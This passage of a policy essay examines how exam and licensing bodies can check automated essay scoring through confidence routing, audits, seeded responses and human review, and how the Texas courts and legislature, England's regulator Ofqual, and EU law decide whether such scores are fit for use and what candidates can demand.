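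*Beyond the Score* (2025) applied a more formal method, conformal prediction, to essays. The engine returns a set of scores that should include the human score at least 90 per cent of the time. In a common version, the board takes 999 human-scored essays that the engine was not trained on. For each, it calculates 1 − p, where p is the probability the engine gave to the human score, and it uses the 900th smallest result as the limit. The set for a new essay contains every score to which the engine gives a probability of at least 1 minus that limit. If the cut score is 4, an essay with a set of 4 and 5 passes either way, but one with a set of 3 and 4 goes to a person because it could pass or fail.

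The models in that study met the 90 per cent target on every collection of essays. But the target is an average across all candidates, so an engine could reach it with 92.5 per cent for a group that makes up four-fifths of candidates and only 80 per cent for everyone else. The guarantee also applies only to new essays that resemble the calibration essays, and it treats the human score as the true one.

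Someone also has to choose the threshold. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes two earlier approaches. One sets the threshold on development data so that errors in the automated scores stay within a limit. The other maximises Youden's index, which here would be

share of errors caught + share of correct scores left alone − 1

This index gives both shares the same weight whatever the stakes, so a licensing board would do better to set a limit on errors.

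A confidence threshold doesn't catch wrong scores that the engine assigns with high confidence. If software loses the text of an essay, the engine receives a blank page and can give it a zero with high confidence. An engine that systematically marks down a dialect may also assign those scores with high confidence. A board can add a second rule that sends essays near the cut score to people. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) supports this rule for handwritten university exams. AI and human totals correlated at 0.97, but the AI's were 0.68 marks higher on average, and the study concluded that AI should not replace instructors for students near a grade boundary. The rule still misses candidates whose scores are far from the boundary because of a large error.

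Sending some essays to a person also raises a fairness problem. Joanna Williamson points out that people and machines in practice apply slightly different criteria, so the candidates who wrote those essays are not assessed in quite the same way as the rest. The board has to check which groups this affects.

### What a random audit can find

In the design with the least human work, the engine's score stands for everyone and people rescore a random sample. Confident errors are as likely to enter the sample as any others. If a share e of all scores is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is

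(1 − e)ⁿ

If 0.2 per cent of essays are scored wrongly, an audit of 500 will find one error on average, but 37 per cent of such audits (0.998⁵⁰⁰) will find none. The board would have to check about 1,500 essays for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If 100,000 people take the test, 200 will have a wrong score, and an audit that finds one of them will leave the other 199 uncorrected unless it leads to a wider search.

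Audits measure common errors much better than rare ones. If 5 per cent of scores are wrong, a sample of 500 should contain about 25 errors, and the board can estimate the rate to within about two percentage points.

An auditor can also disagree with a correct score. Suppose two careful raters differ by at least two points on 1 per cent of essays. An audit of 500 would then find about five large gaps that reflect only ordinary disagreement, alongside the one real error, and an expert would have to examine all six. The routine human scoring in Massachusetts probably included many essays with faulty scores, yet the problem came to light because a teacher reported it.

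Choosing essays by risk can find some faults by reading far fewer essays. Suppose the engine gave 2,000 zeros, and all 200 wrong scores were among them. Reading 50 of the zeros would give the board a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong score. This check finds only the kinds of fault that someone has thought of, so the board still needs a random sample as well.

Neither kind of audit reveals a bias that the engine shares with the auditors. Joanna Williamson concludes that this design places a large burden on the testing body to prove validity, reliability and lack of bias, and that experts have not agreed on what would be enough.

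### Do people correct a score they have already seen?

Having a person review every machine score may not be safer than an audit, because there is a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The reviewer may also anchor on the score, staying too close to the first number they saw, whatever its source.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers, a list showing which of the five were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong: the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own. These were the average distances from the deserved score:

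| | "Colleague's" score | "AI's" score |
|---|---|---|
| Work deserved 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Work deserved 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The original error was 3 points, so about half or more of it remained after the review, even though the teachers could have counted the correct answers. When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an AI. The researchers estimate the difference at 22 per cent after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location, while the raw averages differ by 14 per cent. When the score was too generous, believing it came from an AI made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

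The experiment had no group that graded without seeing a score, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), a separate trial that the same researchers registered, includes such a group and tests whether explanations help teachers reject bad advice. The registry lists no results yet. Trained raters scoring an essay with a rubric might do better than teachers answering a survey, or they might do worse because an essay has no list of correct answers.

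The choice of checker also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting AI-generated labels and found that those who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected. Sceptics changed more labels that were already right but were more accurate overall. A board that recruits enthusiasts to oversee its engine may therefore get weaker checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

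Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who were told about possible errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82 per cent of the others. But people who notice that there are errors may still fail to correct the right ones.

People can also give a machine's output too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the case, although both came partly from the same information. The researchers concluded that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a person or the AI than to a person with AI assistance.

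For essays, the simplest protection is to hide the machine's score until the rater has recorded their own. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends withholding the AI's decision this way. Doing so takes as long as an ordinary human reading, but it gives the board an independent score.

### Monitoring and stopping

Candidates, questions and hosted models all change after launch, so a board has to keep checking. It can mix seeded responses into the live stream, which are essays whose scores experts have already agreed. These pass through the same software as real essays, so they can reveal lost text as well as changes in the engine. Detecting a fault that affects 0.2 per cent of essays at random, with 95 per cent probability, would take about 1,500 seeds, the same number of essays as an audit would need. But nobody has to read the seeds again, so using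 1,500 costs little. The seeds should include off-topic essays, padded essays, essays with planted instructions and work from different groups, because they can only reveal problems with the kinds of essay they include.

The board can also test the reviewers by seeding their queue with essays that have deliberately wrong machine scores and counting how many they correct. It would then replace the wrong scores before releasing any results. Joanna Williamson says the effectiveness of human checking needs continuous monitoring, and seeding measures it directly.

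Reliable alarms for individual groups take longer. Suppose the board runs its exam every week and has people score 50 randomly chosen essays from each of ten groups. If machine and human scores correlate at 0.75, each group's weekly SMD has a standard error of about 0.10. At the usual 5 per cent level, 200 tests over 20 weeks would produce about ten false alarms. An alarm set at three standard errors would produce fewer than one, but it would detect a real shift of 0.15 in only about 7 per cent of weeks. Pooling eight weeks of essays would raise the chance of detecting it to almost 90 per cent. By then the board would have reported eight weeks of biased scores, so a small group may need a larger sample from the start.

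An alarm is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand what it will trigger. The licensing board might adopt rules like these:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A seeded essay gets a score two or more points off | Hold all results until the cause is known |
| A group's SMD exceeds 0.15 by more than chance would explain | Return to human scoring and review that group's earlier scores |
| Too many confident scores prove wrong in the audit | Stop relying on confidence to choose essays for human scoring |
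| The provider changes the model | Suspend machine scoring until the new version passes its tests |

The hardest decision is what to rescore. Joanna Williamson asks whether one wrong score that nobody can explain would require people to rescore every response. If the board finds the cause, it can rescore only the affected essays, but people will then have judged those candidates by slightly different criteria than the engine applied to the rest. A board with a neural engine should expect some errors it cannot explain, and needs enough raters on call to rescore everything.

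### Does enough checking cancel the savings?

A safe amount of human checking may cost as much as human scoring. The table below shows roughly how many readings each design needs for 100,000 essays. It assumes that the machine check flags 5 per cent of essays, that two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut 20 per cent of the time, and that routing sends a quarter of essays to people.

| Design | Human readings |
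|---|---|
| One rater | 100,000 |
| Two raters, with a third if they disagree about passing | 220,000 |
| One rater, with the machine as a check | 105,000 |
| One rater and the machine, with another rater if they disagree about passing | 120,000 |
| Machine scores, routing and an audit of 1,500 | 26,500 |
| Machine scores and an audit of 1,500 | 1,500 |

A programme that now uses two raters would save about half its human readings by replacing one rater with a machine. England's exams usually have one marker, so pairing a human with a machine would increase the work. Joanna Williamson therefore sees no efficiency gain in having people review every machine score, though the data would be valuable for research.

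The objection is therefore right about the designs that depend least on the engine, at least where one rater is the norm. Routing and auditing save a great deal only because people don't read most of the essays, and for the unread essays the board can rely only on its evidence about the engine. Human checking can make up for weak evidence when people score every essay independently and their scores can override the machine's, but a random audit of 1.5 per cent cannot.

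Validation also has costs. Casabianca and colleagues warn that the work needed to support scores from an off-the-shelf model may make the model less economical than testing bodies hope. Schneider and colleagues, cited by Joanna Williamson, recommend testing a scoring engine on human-scored answers from each new exam, but admit that this greatly reduces the benefit of automation. An extra 2,000 human readings would make little difference to the savings of a programme with 100,000 candidates, but would use up most of the savings for an exam with 3,000.

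Having people read fewer responses also reduces the number of people who can check scores. In England, many examiners are practising teachers who mark for a few weeks a year and use what they learn in their classrooms. If exam boards stop hiring them, fewer people will be able to recognise a wrong score. A board that has to switch off its scoring engine in the middle of an exam season may also not find enough examiners to replace it.

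## Who decides whether the evidence is sufficient?

In Texas, a committee of measurement experts appointed by the state's education commissioner decides whether a validation study's figures are good enough. School districts that challenged the result in court in 2024 lost. England's exam regulator does not allow AI to be the sole marker, however good the figures. The European Union leaves most of the checking to the scoring system's supplier.

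Who decides matters because different deciders bear different losses. The rule p > L / (L + G) gives a threshold of 0.95 when using unfit scores is 19 times as bad as refusing fit ones, but only for someone who counts every loss, whoever bears it. A testing body that would bear only a nineteenth of the harm, perhaps as refunds and bad publicity, and keep all the savings has a threshold of 0.5. A regulator that would take the full blame for a scandal but get credit for only a tenth of the savings has a threshold of 19/19.1, or over 0.99, so it will refuse some engines that would do more good than harm.

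Deciders also differ in what they know, what they can see and whom they answer to. In rough terms:

| Decider | Expertise in measurement | Independence | Access to the data | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the engine | High | None | Full, for its own tests | Its customers |
| Testing body or licensing board | Varies | Partial, since it saves money | Whatever its contract secures | Its government or members |
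| Expert committee | High | Depends on who appoints it | What the testing body supplies | Whoever appointed it |
| Regulator | Fairly high | High | Can demand it | Ministers and parliament |
| Court | Low without expert witnesses | High | Only through the parties | Higher courts |

Nobody in the table combines deep expertise, real independence and full access to the data.

### What makers and users owe each other

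The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American professional code, makes validation a shared job. The test's developer supplies evidence and reasons for every use it intends. The user, such as a licensing board, is ultimately responsible for judging that evidence in its own setting. If the board wants to use the scores in a way the developer did not validate, it must justify that use and, if necessary, collect new evidence.

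A board that buys an engine validated on school essays cannot blame the vendor's study if the engine gives competent social workers failing scores. The board's position is even weaker with a prompted LLM, because the company behind the model sells a general-purpose tool and may have made no claims about scoring essays. A board that writes its own prompt takes on the developer's duties as well as the user's.

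The code also has a standard on automated scoring, which calls for a record of what responses look like at each score level and of the theoretical and empirical grounds for the algorithm. A board using a prompted LLM could document the responses and provide empirical grounds, but it would find theoretical grounds harder to provide because the model is opaque.

The three associations behind the code cannot enforce it, and it sets no minimum level of agreement between machine and human scores. They are revising it, but in January 2026 Joanna Williamson still relied on the 2014 edition, which is older than today's generative models. Newer guidelines from two international testing associations deal with AI more directly. In Williamson's summary, they call for methods that internal and external experts can explain and evaluate, and for clear criteria for judging automated scores.

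External experts can only evaluate what they can see, and Williamson notes that companies are often unwilling to disclose details of their scoring engines. A board can best deal with this before it signs a contract, when it can still insist on the machine and human scores for every essay in the validation sample, including any the vendor would otherwise have left out.

### The Texas statute and its committee

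Under Texas law in 2024, the state could not give a test until an entity independent of the Texas Education Agency, and of any other developer of the test, had found it valid and reliable based on empirical evidence. The law also required the commissioner of education, Mike Morath, to appoint a technical advisory committee of national testing experts. The agency relied on that committee for the finding.

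The law requires a single judgment about the test, but Texas uses the scores both to describe pupils' progress and to grade schools. Cronbach and Kane hold that each use needs its own evidence.

The legislature had also created the need for machine scoring. From the 2022–23 school year, it capped multiple-choice questions at 75 per cent of the points. In 2024 the tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, and the agency had 21 days to report results, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The commissioner told legislators that automated scoring would be necessary without more money, which apparently never came. The court called automated grading a necessity for this reason. A tight budget and a short deadline make it harder to refuse an engine, but they are not evidence that its scores are fit for use.

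Five school districts sued on 12 August 2024, three days before the year's school ratings were due, and 28 more joined on the morning of the hearing. The plaintiff school districts argued in their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) that the commissioner had introduced computer scoring without making sure that the tests stayed valid and reliable. A trial judge heard evidence for two days in September and blocked the ratings, and the commissioner appealed.

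### Why the districts lost

Texas officials are generally immune from lawsuits unless they act outside their legal authority (*ultra vires*). The districts therefore had to show that the commissioner had broken the law. Showing only that the scoring engine was worse than it should be would not have been enough. Two of their four claims concerned the timing of the rating rules, and the other two were that the committee was not independent and that machine scoring was unreliable. The appeals court rejected all four in July 2025.

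The districts argued that the committee was not independent because the law has it advise the agency on developing valid and reliable tests, which made its members part of the development team. The court replied that advising on a test that a contractor builds is different from building it, and that experts could never give advice in time to be useful if doing so disqualified them. It read "independent" in its ordinary sense of not being controlled by someone else, and found no evidence that the commissioner or the agency had controlled the committee's conclusions.

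That reading is reasonable, but it leaves out two other ways a judge can lack independence. An adviser who recommended a design may be slow to find fault with it, even if nobody applies pressure. Experts can also share assumptions. Andrew Ho, the Harvard professor who testified about the engine as a member of the Texas committee, also sat on advisory committees in California, New York, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Maryland. Such overlap lets states share scarce expertise, but it also means that approvals in several states are not entirely separate evidence.

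The claim about the engine failed for lack of expert testimony. Ho told the trial court that automated scoring saved time and money and did better than a second human reader would. James Pellegrino, another committee member, testified that he knew of no evidence that it was invalid or unreliable. The state's witnesses, including these two, gave 160 pages of testimony. The districts called experienced school administrators, none of whom claimed expertise in standardised tests. The court held that such a technical matter requires expert testimony, so the administrators' doubts legally counted as no evidence.

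One administrator could not explain a fall of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science results. The agency's director of assessment offered another explanation, that the pandemic had closed schools when those pupils were in first grade. The court added that among more than 100 million answers, some surprising results are certain to occur by chance.

Chance is a good explanation for a few odd results picked out of millions, but a weaker one for a large fall in a large group. If about half the pupils reach the standard each year, the difference between two equally able year groups of 100 pupils has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a fall of 8 points. With 1,000 pupils in each year group, the standard error is about 2 points, and chance is a poor explanation for the same fall. Even then, the questions, the teaching or the pandemic could have caused it.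 The court was therefore right that the fall did not show a fault in the engine, but its argument from large numbers does not rule out a problem.

The districts also cited an early study that called the automated scoring unsuccessful. The state's experts explained that this study was a field test, a first trial in which people score the answers so that developers can improve the engine. They added that the engine later met the performance criteria for every question. The opinion does not specify those criteria.

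The court also dismissed the claim because state law does not specify hand or machine scoring and leaves the question of validity to the committee, which had answered it. Because the commissioner had followed that procedure, he could not have exceeded his authority, whatever the quality of the engine. The court wrote that judges can decide "only whether it is legal, not whether it is wise or fair". The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the Texas engine is accurate.

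### The dissent's case for access to the data

One of the three judges, April Farris, agreed that the state should publish the ratings but objected to dismissing the scoring claim for good. Her partial dissent from the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' ruling concerns discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can require the other to hand over evidence. The districts had repeatedly asked for discovery and received none. The trial judge ruled less than a month after the commissioner asked to have the case dismissed.

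Farris argued that a court cannot require expert evidence and also deny a party the material an expert would need to examine. The commissioner had been closely involved in developing the test and had plenty of evidence, which left the districts in what Farris called "a lopsided evidentiary situation". She wrote that the districts were entitled to look at the data, even though it might show nothing wrong.

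The majority answered that the districts wanted far too much. They had asked for spreadsheets of rescoring requests, science results, essay scores and measures of pupils' growth over several years, broken down by school and type of student. Some of the documents did not exist, and the contractor held others. The majority compared the request to fishing in a pond of millions of test answers. It contrasted this with an earlier case about a stray golf ball, in which the open question was whether the man who hit it was working for the city at the time.

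A much smaller request could have met this objection. Texas has both the engine and a person score a random sample of responses, and none of the spreadsheets the majority describes was a request for that sample. Suppose the state had given an expert 3,000 of those responses, with names removed, including 600 by English learners. If machine and human scores correlate at 0.75, the expert could have estimated the SMD for English learners with a standard error of about 0.03. That estimate would have been evidence about the engine, though it would not have settled whether the human scores were right.

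Farris also noticed a disagreement about who decides whether the test is valid and reliable. The majority said the committee does. The commissioner had argued that the legislature gave him that discretion, and the districts said it belonged to an independent third party. Neither side had asked the court to decide the case on this ground, and Farris would have let the trial court consider it first.

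Courts are also slow. The 2024 ratings were due in August of that year, but the appeals court did not clear them for release until the following July. Parents had no ratings during those months, and pupils would have had wrong scores throughout that time if the districts had been right.

### What Texas changed afterwards

The legislature rewrote the rule within months. The governor signed House Bill 8 on 17 September 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 8* (2025). The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) gives recent lawsuits as one reason for the reform. The Texas Legislature's new wording allows either the state's advisory committees or an independent entity to find a test valid and reliable, and the commissioner decides whether that entity is independent.

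A district can no longer object that the committee is the wrong body, because the law now names it. If the commissioner prefers a different reviewer, he decides whether that reviewer is independent of his agency. The finding must still rest on empirical evidence.

The same act gives teachers more say over the questions than over the scoring engine. About 40 teachers review each question the agency develops, and at least three-quarters of those taking part must agree that it suits the grade and is free from bias and factual error. Teachers also help set the grading standards for the writing section. The provisions do not specify whether a person or a machine should apply those standards, and they give teachers no vote on whether a machine has applied them properly.

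The act also replaces STAAR from the 2027–28 school year. The advocacy group Raise Your Hand Texas (2025) points out that the act keeps the basic system of A to F ratings. The committee will therefore have to judge new tests with the same consequences for schools, and evidence about the engine's performance on STAAR will only partly apply to them.

### Why England requires a human marker

In September 2023, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, wrote to all the bodies it regulates to say that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules (Ofqual, 2024). No exam board had yet put forward a validated AI system that could mark without a human. The rules apply to about 240 organisations, which issue some 11 million certificates a year.

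The ban has two grounds. First, Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who uses criteria to judge what a learner has attained. An engine would not meet this definition even if it agreed perfectly with the best examiners. Second, Ofqual sees a risk that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency would make marking unfair. Better evidence could answer only the second objection, but Ofqual has said it may amend its rules, so enough evidence might persuade it to change the definition.

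Some automated marking falls outside the ban. Ofqual follows a government definition of AI as adaptive and autonomous, and it does not count computer marking as AI when human experts have clearly set the marking scheme. A program that checks multiple-choice answers against a key is plainly allowed. A feature-based engine is harder to classify, because designers choose its features but training sets their weights.

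Marking also has to take account of all the evidence a candidate is allowed to present, a condition that would be hard for a neural engine to meet even with a human marker alongside. Joanna Williamson points out that, without further study, nobody could tell whether an AI system had scored only the first half of an answer. An exam board could test for this by replacing the second half of good essays with nonsense and checking whether the scores fall.

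Critics call such demands a double standard, since nobody can look inside an examiner's head either. Williamson discusses a reply by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that a machine should be compared with people working under institutional procedures, not with a single mind. Courts, for example, have procedures designed to counter bias and other failings in individual judges. Exam boards have similar procedures for their markers. This is a good reason not to excuse an opaque engine just because people are opaque too. It is a weaker reason to require that every mark come from a person, because a board can also set up checks on an engine.

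The stronger argument for a human marker may be about consent. Students in England expect experts to judge their work, and Williamson warns that a system could satisfy specialists but remain incomprehensible to the students and the public who depend on it. Ofqual has experience of this problem from 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and it designed a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. After public protests, the government dropped the results within days.

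Ofqual also answers to Parliament. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told the Commons education committee on 13 January 2026 that AI was not ready to mark GCSEs and A levels, as Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports. The next day Ofqual published Williamson's paper, and Bauckham told teachers in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that AI would not take over exam marking any time soon.

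A rule against using AI as the sole marker does not specify how much a person has to do, such as whether it is enough to glance at each machine score or to watch only the overall statistics. Williamson calls this a key question for the regulator. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from an awarding body to the centres that teach its courses, makes assessors fully accountable for their marks and tells them to evaluate the AI's output critically. But the Greek teachers who reviewed wrong scores left about half or more of the error in place, so a named person can be accountable for a mark that the AI largely determined.

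### The 2026 update and the industry's response

Ofqual replaced its policy paper on regulating AI on 16 July 2026, at the request of the education, science and business secretaries. The business secretary had not been among those who requested the first version, and the aims now include innovation and growth in the sector. This gives Ofqual more reason to consider the savings from a good scoring engine. It did not loosen its rules, however, and its notice states that its regulatory approach "remains the same". BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reproduces the notice in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

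In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a trade and professional body, welcomes the update and calls for regulation to keep developing along with the evidence. It argues that AI should be judged on whether it can make the existing process more accurate, consistent and fair, rather than on whether it is perfect, since human markers also tire and drift. It treats human oversight as part of responsible use.

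As evidence, the association cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time, over tens of thousands of responses. The system passed responses to people when its confidence was low. The association does not say what the questions were, how often two people would have agreed, or whether the 91 per cent includes the responses passed to people. A regulator could not approve an engine on that basis, but it could reasonably ask for the full study.

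*The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* gives the view of a supplier, RM, which is adding AI marking to the platform it sells to exam bodies. RM reports that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's rules seem to allow. The same system, with the same evidence, could set scores on its own in one country and only assist an examiner in another. Differences between the exams or candidates could justify this. Otherwise, either at least one regulator has misjudged the evidence or the two weigh the losses differently.

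### Federal review of American school tests

American states also answer to the federal government for some of their tests. Federal law requires them to test reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school, and science less often. The tests must be valid and reliable and follow recognised professional standards. The US Department of Education has outside experts review the evidence each state submits, in a process called peer review. The department then tells the state whether the test meets the requirements and what is missing.

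Peer reviewers are more independent of a state than a committee appointed by its own commissioner. But they mainly read technical reports and other documents that the state has chosen to submit, and they do not rescore pupils' essays. They review the whole testing programme, including its security and its link to the curriculum, so scoring is one topic among many. They also usually review a new test after pupils have taken it, so they can make a state repair its evidence for future years but are unlikely to stop the first set of wrong scores.

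In Texas, House Bill 8 requires compliance with federal peer review and requires tests to meet "industry standards of validity and reliability". Federal peer review refers to professional standards, which leave developers and users to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. None of the three sets a minimum level of accuracy.

Most licensing and language tests have no such review. A professional board that scores essays by machine may answer only to its members or to the state that gave it its powers.

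### The EU AI Act and self-assessment

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats education as a high-risk use of AI, including systems that determine admission or evaluate learning outcomes. An engine that scores a school-leaving exam clearly falls in this category. An engine that scores a licensing exam not run by a school or college is a less certain case, because the wording on learning outcomes refers to educational and vocational training institutions.

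The Act puts most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, examine its data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In education, the provider does this itself, without an outside certifier. National authorities can ask for the documents later and act against a system that falls short.

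A testing body can become a provider without building a model. If it takes a general-purpose model that was not classed as high-risk and uses it to mark exams, it has changed the system's purpose, and the provider's duties can pass to it. A licensing board that wrote its own prompt would then make, use and certify the same scoring engine.

A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment, so a board that uses a hosted model has to notice when the company updates it.

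An exception in the Act could favour cautious designs. A system may fall outside the high-risk category if it only detects departures from earlier patterns in human decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. An exam body might rely on this for an engine that flags raters who have become unusually harsh, but it could not do so for an engine whose score counts towards the result.

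Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards for providers were not ready. Which date applies depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### Does anyone set a number or publish the evidence?

None of these authorities has set a minimum level of agreement or a maximum bias for automated scores:

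| Authority | What it asks for | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Professional *Standards* | Evidence for each intended use | Whatever the testing body releases |
| Texas law | A finding of validity and reliability on empirical evidence | The agency's reports on scoring |
| Ofqual | A human judgement in marking | Policy and research papers |
| Federal peer review | Documents showing technical quality | Decision letters and reviewers' notes |
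| EU AI Act | An "appropriate" level of accuracy | A register entry and instructions that state the accuracy |

The people who build or buy a scoring engine often set the numerical criteria it must meet, and they also stand to save money if it is used. The Texas engine met "performance criteria", and Massachusetts had criteria for its 2018 trial.

There are good reasons not to set a minimum QWK in law. QWK depends on how much candidates differ, so a minimum of 0.70 would be easy to meet for one exam and very hard for another. Joanna Williamson cites ETS guidance that no single threshold suits every test, and that each testing body should justify its own based on how the test is designed and how its scores are used. David Williamson and colleagues, whose framework made 0.70 popular, wrote that stricter criteria may be advisable when a machine scores alone, but did not say how strict.

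Steve Ferrara and Saed Qunbar suggest accepting a partly opaque scoring engine if it is at least as accurate as human raters and a "significant" portion of its features is explainable and relevant to the construct. Joanna Williamson suggests that this portion might be measured by calculating how much of the variation in scores the explainable features account for. Researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as explainable or how much would be enough.

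The amount of evidence published also varies. Rhode Island has published its engine's QWK for its essay questions, so outsiders can compare it with the agreement between human scorers. The EU's register would show a provider's claimed accuracy, but not the essays or scores behind it. Authorities cannot simply release everything, because pupils' essays raise privacy concerns and test questions lose their value once candidates have seen them. They can still release tables of machine scores against human scores for each question and group, as long as no group is small enough to identify individuals.

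A law could also let experts choose the criteria but require the testing body to publish them before the validation study and the results afterwards. The experts could then no longer choose criteria to fit the results. A court could determine that a result of 0.74 missed a published minimum of 0.80, even if it could not judge whether 0.80 was high enough.

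## What can a test taker demand when a machine has set the score?

Suppose a candidate fails a licensing board's exam after getting a 3 on the essay. The candidate might ask whether a machine scored the essay, whether a person will rescore it, why the essay got a 3, and what evidence shows that the engine is accurate enough to decide who gets a licence. Large tests commonly offer human rescoring, usually for a fee. European law supports the first three demands if no person took part in the scoring, but the demand for evidence has the weakest legal backing.

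### Finding out that a machine scored the response

A candidate who doesn't know that a machine set the score cannot use any rule about machine scoring. Pearson runs PTE Academic, an English test for university and visa applicants, and tells candidates in its *PTE Help Center* that an algorithm grades all results. However, Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners* describes a combination of automated scoring and expert human assessment. The two documents may date from different times, but a candidate who reads both cannot tell whether a person scored a particular answer.

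The scores section of ETS's TOEFL rules for 2026–27 does not mention machines. TOEFL Resources, an independent website, quotes another ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" and human raters review a sample. According to the site, a person and a machine used to score every response. If the quotation refers to TOEFL, as the site believes, candidates have lost an independent human score.

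Texas publicly describes how its hybrid scoring works, but doesn't tell families whether a person or a machine scored their child's essay. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature, *An Act relating to parental rights regarding the use of machine grading*, proposed notifying parents in writing whenever a machine scores a written answer. It also proposed free rescoring without a machine, but only for students who had failed.

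The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions when collecting their data, which for an exam means before the candidate starts writing. The AI Act adds separate duties to inform people and explain decisions. These duties can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

### Asking for a person to score it again

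The table compares the rules in Pearson's *Requesting a PTE Rescore or Technical Review*, ETS's *TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin* (2026) and the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*. The TOEFL fees come from ETS's price list.

| | PTE Academic | TOEFL iBT | Texas STAAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $160, refunded if the overall score or a main skill score changes | $80 for speaking or writing, $160 for both | $50 if the score does not improve |
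| Deadline | 14 days after the score is available | 30 days after the test | A set period after results |
| Second scorer | A person | "Scoring specialists" | A person |
| Can the score fall? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the second scorer see the first score? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row matters because people who see a wrong score tend to give a score close to it, as the Greek teachers did. A candidate who pays for a second opinion may therefore get one the machine has already influenced.

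Conditions other than fees also limit access to rescoring. A PTE candidate who has already booked another test cannot request a rescore, so someone with a visa deadline may have to choose between the two. A TOEFL candidate loses the right to a review after asking ETS to send the scores to any institution. But the test fee includes reports to four institutions that the candidate names before the test. Taken literally, the rule means that a candidate who uses these free reports gives up the review. To keep the right to a review, the candidate would have to order the four reports later for $116 ($29 each), in addition to the review fee of up to $160.

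A PTE candidate who doubts the human rescore can appeal for $120, but Pearson's *PTE Appeals Policy* limits the appeal to checking whether Pearson followed its procedures, without assessing the answers again.

A candidate who has missed the only score they need has little to lose if their score is lowered, but one who has just reached one required score and wants a higher one could end up with neither.

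### When a score counts as an automated decision

Testing companies charge for human rescoring and set conditions on it, but in the EU it may be a right. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards. For decisions based on contract or consent, these include at least the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

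If the licensing board were in the EU and failed candidates on an engine's score alone, it would be making an automated decision itself. A language test is less straightforward because the testing company supplies the score, but a university or visa office decides how to use it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans and sold the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave a broad outline but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

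The court held that calculating the score can count as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its score, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

This reasoning fits a language test with a minimum score well, because a university that rejects everyone below the minimum relies on the score at least as heavily as the banks did. The same court ruled in 2017 that exam answers also count as personal data, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, who had failed an Irish accountancy exam. It added that candidates cannot use the right to correct their data to improve their answers afterwards, but may be able to use it if part of an answer was lost. A candidate whose essay never reached the scoring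 engine would therefore have a strong claim to a correction.

The argument is weaker if a university weighs the score alongside grades and an interview, or if the machine-scored essay counts for only a small part of the total. Article 22 would also not cover an arrangement like ACT's, where a person independently gives half the essay score. An audit of 1.5 per cent of essays is different, because nobody has read the other 98.5 per cent. However, SCHUFA was about credit, and a court could treat exams differently.

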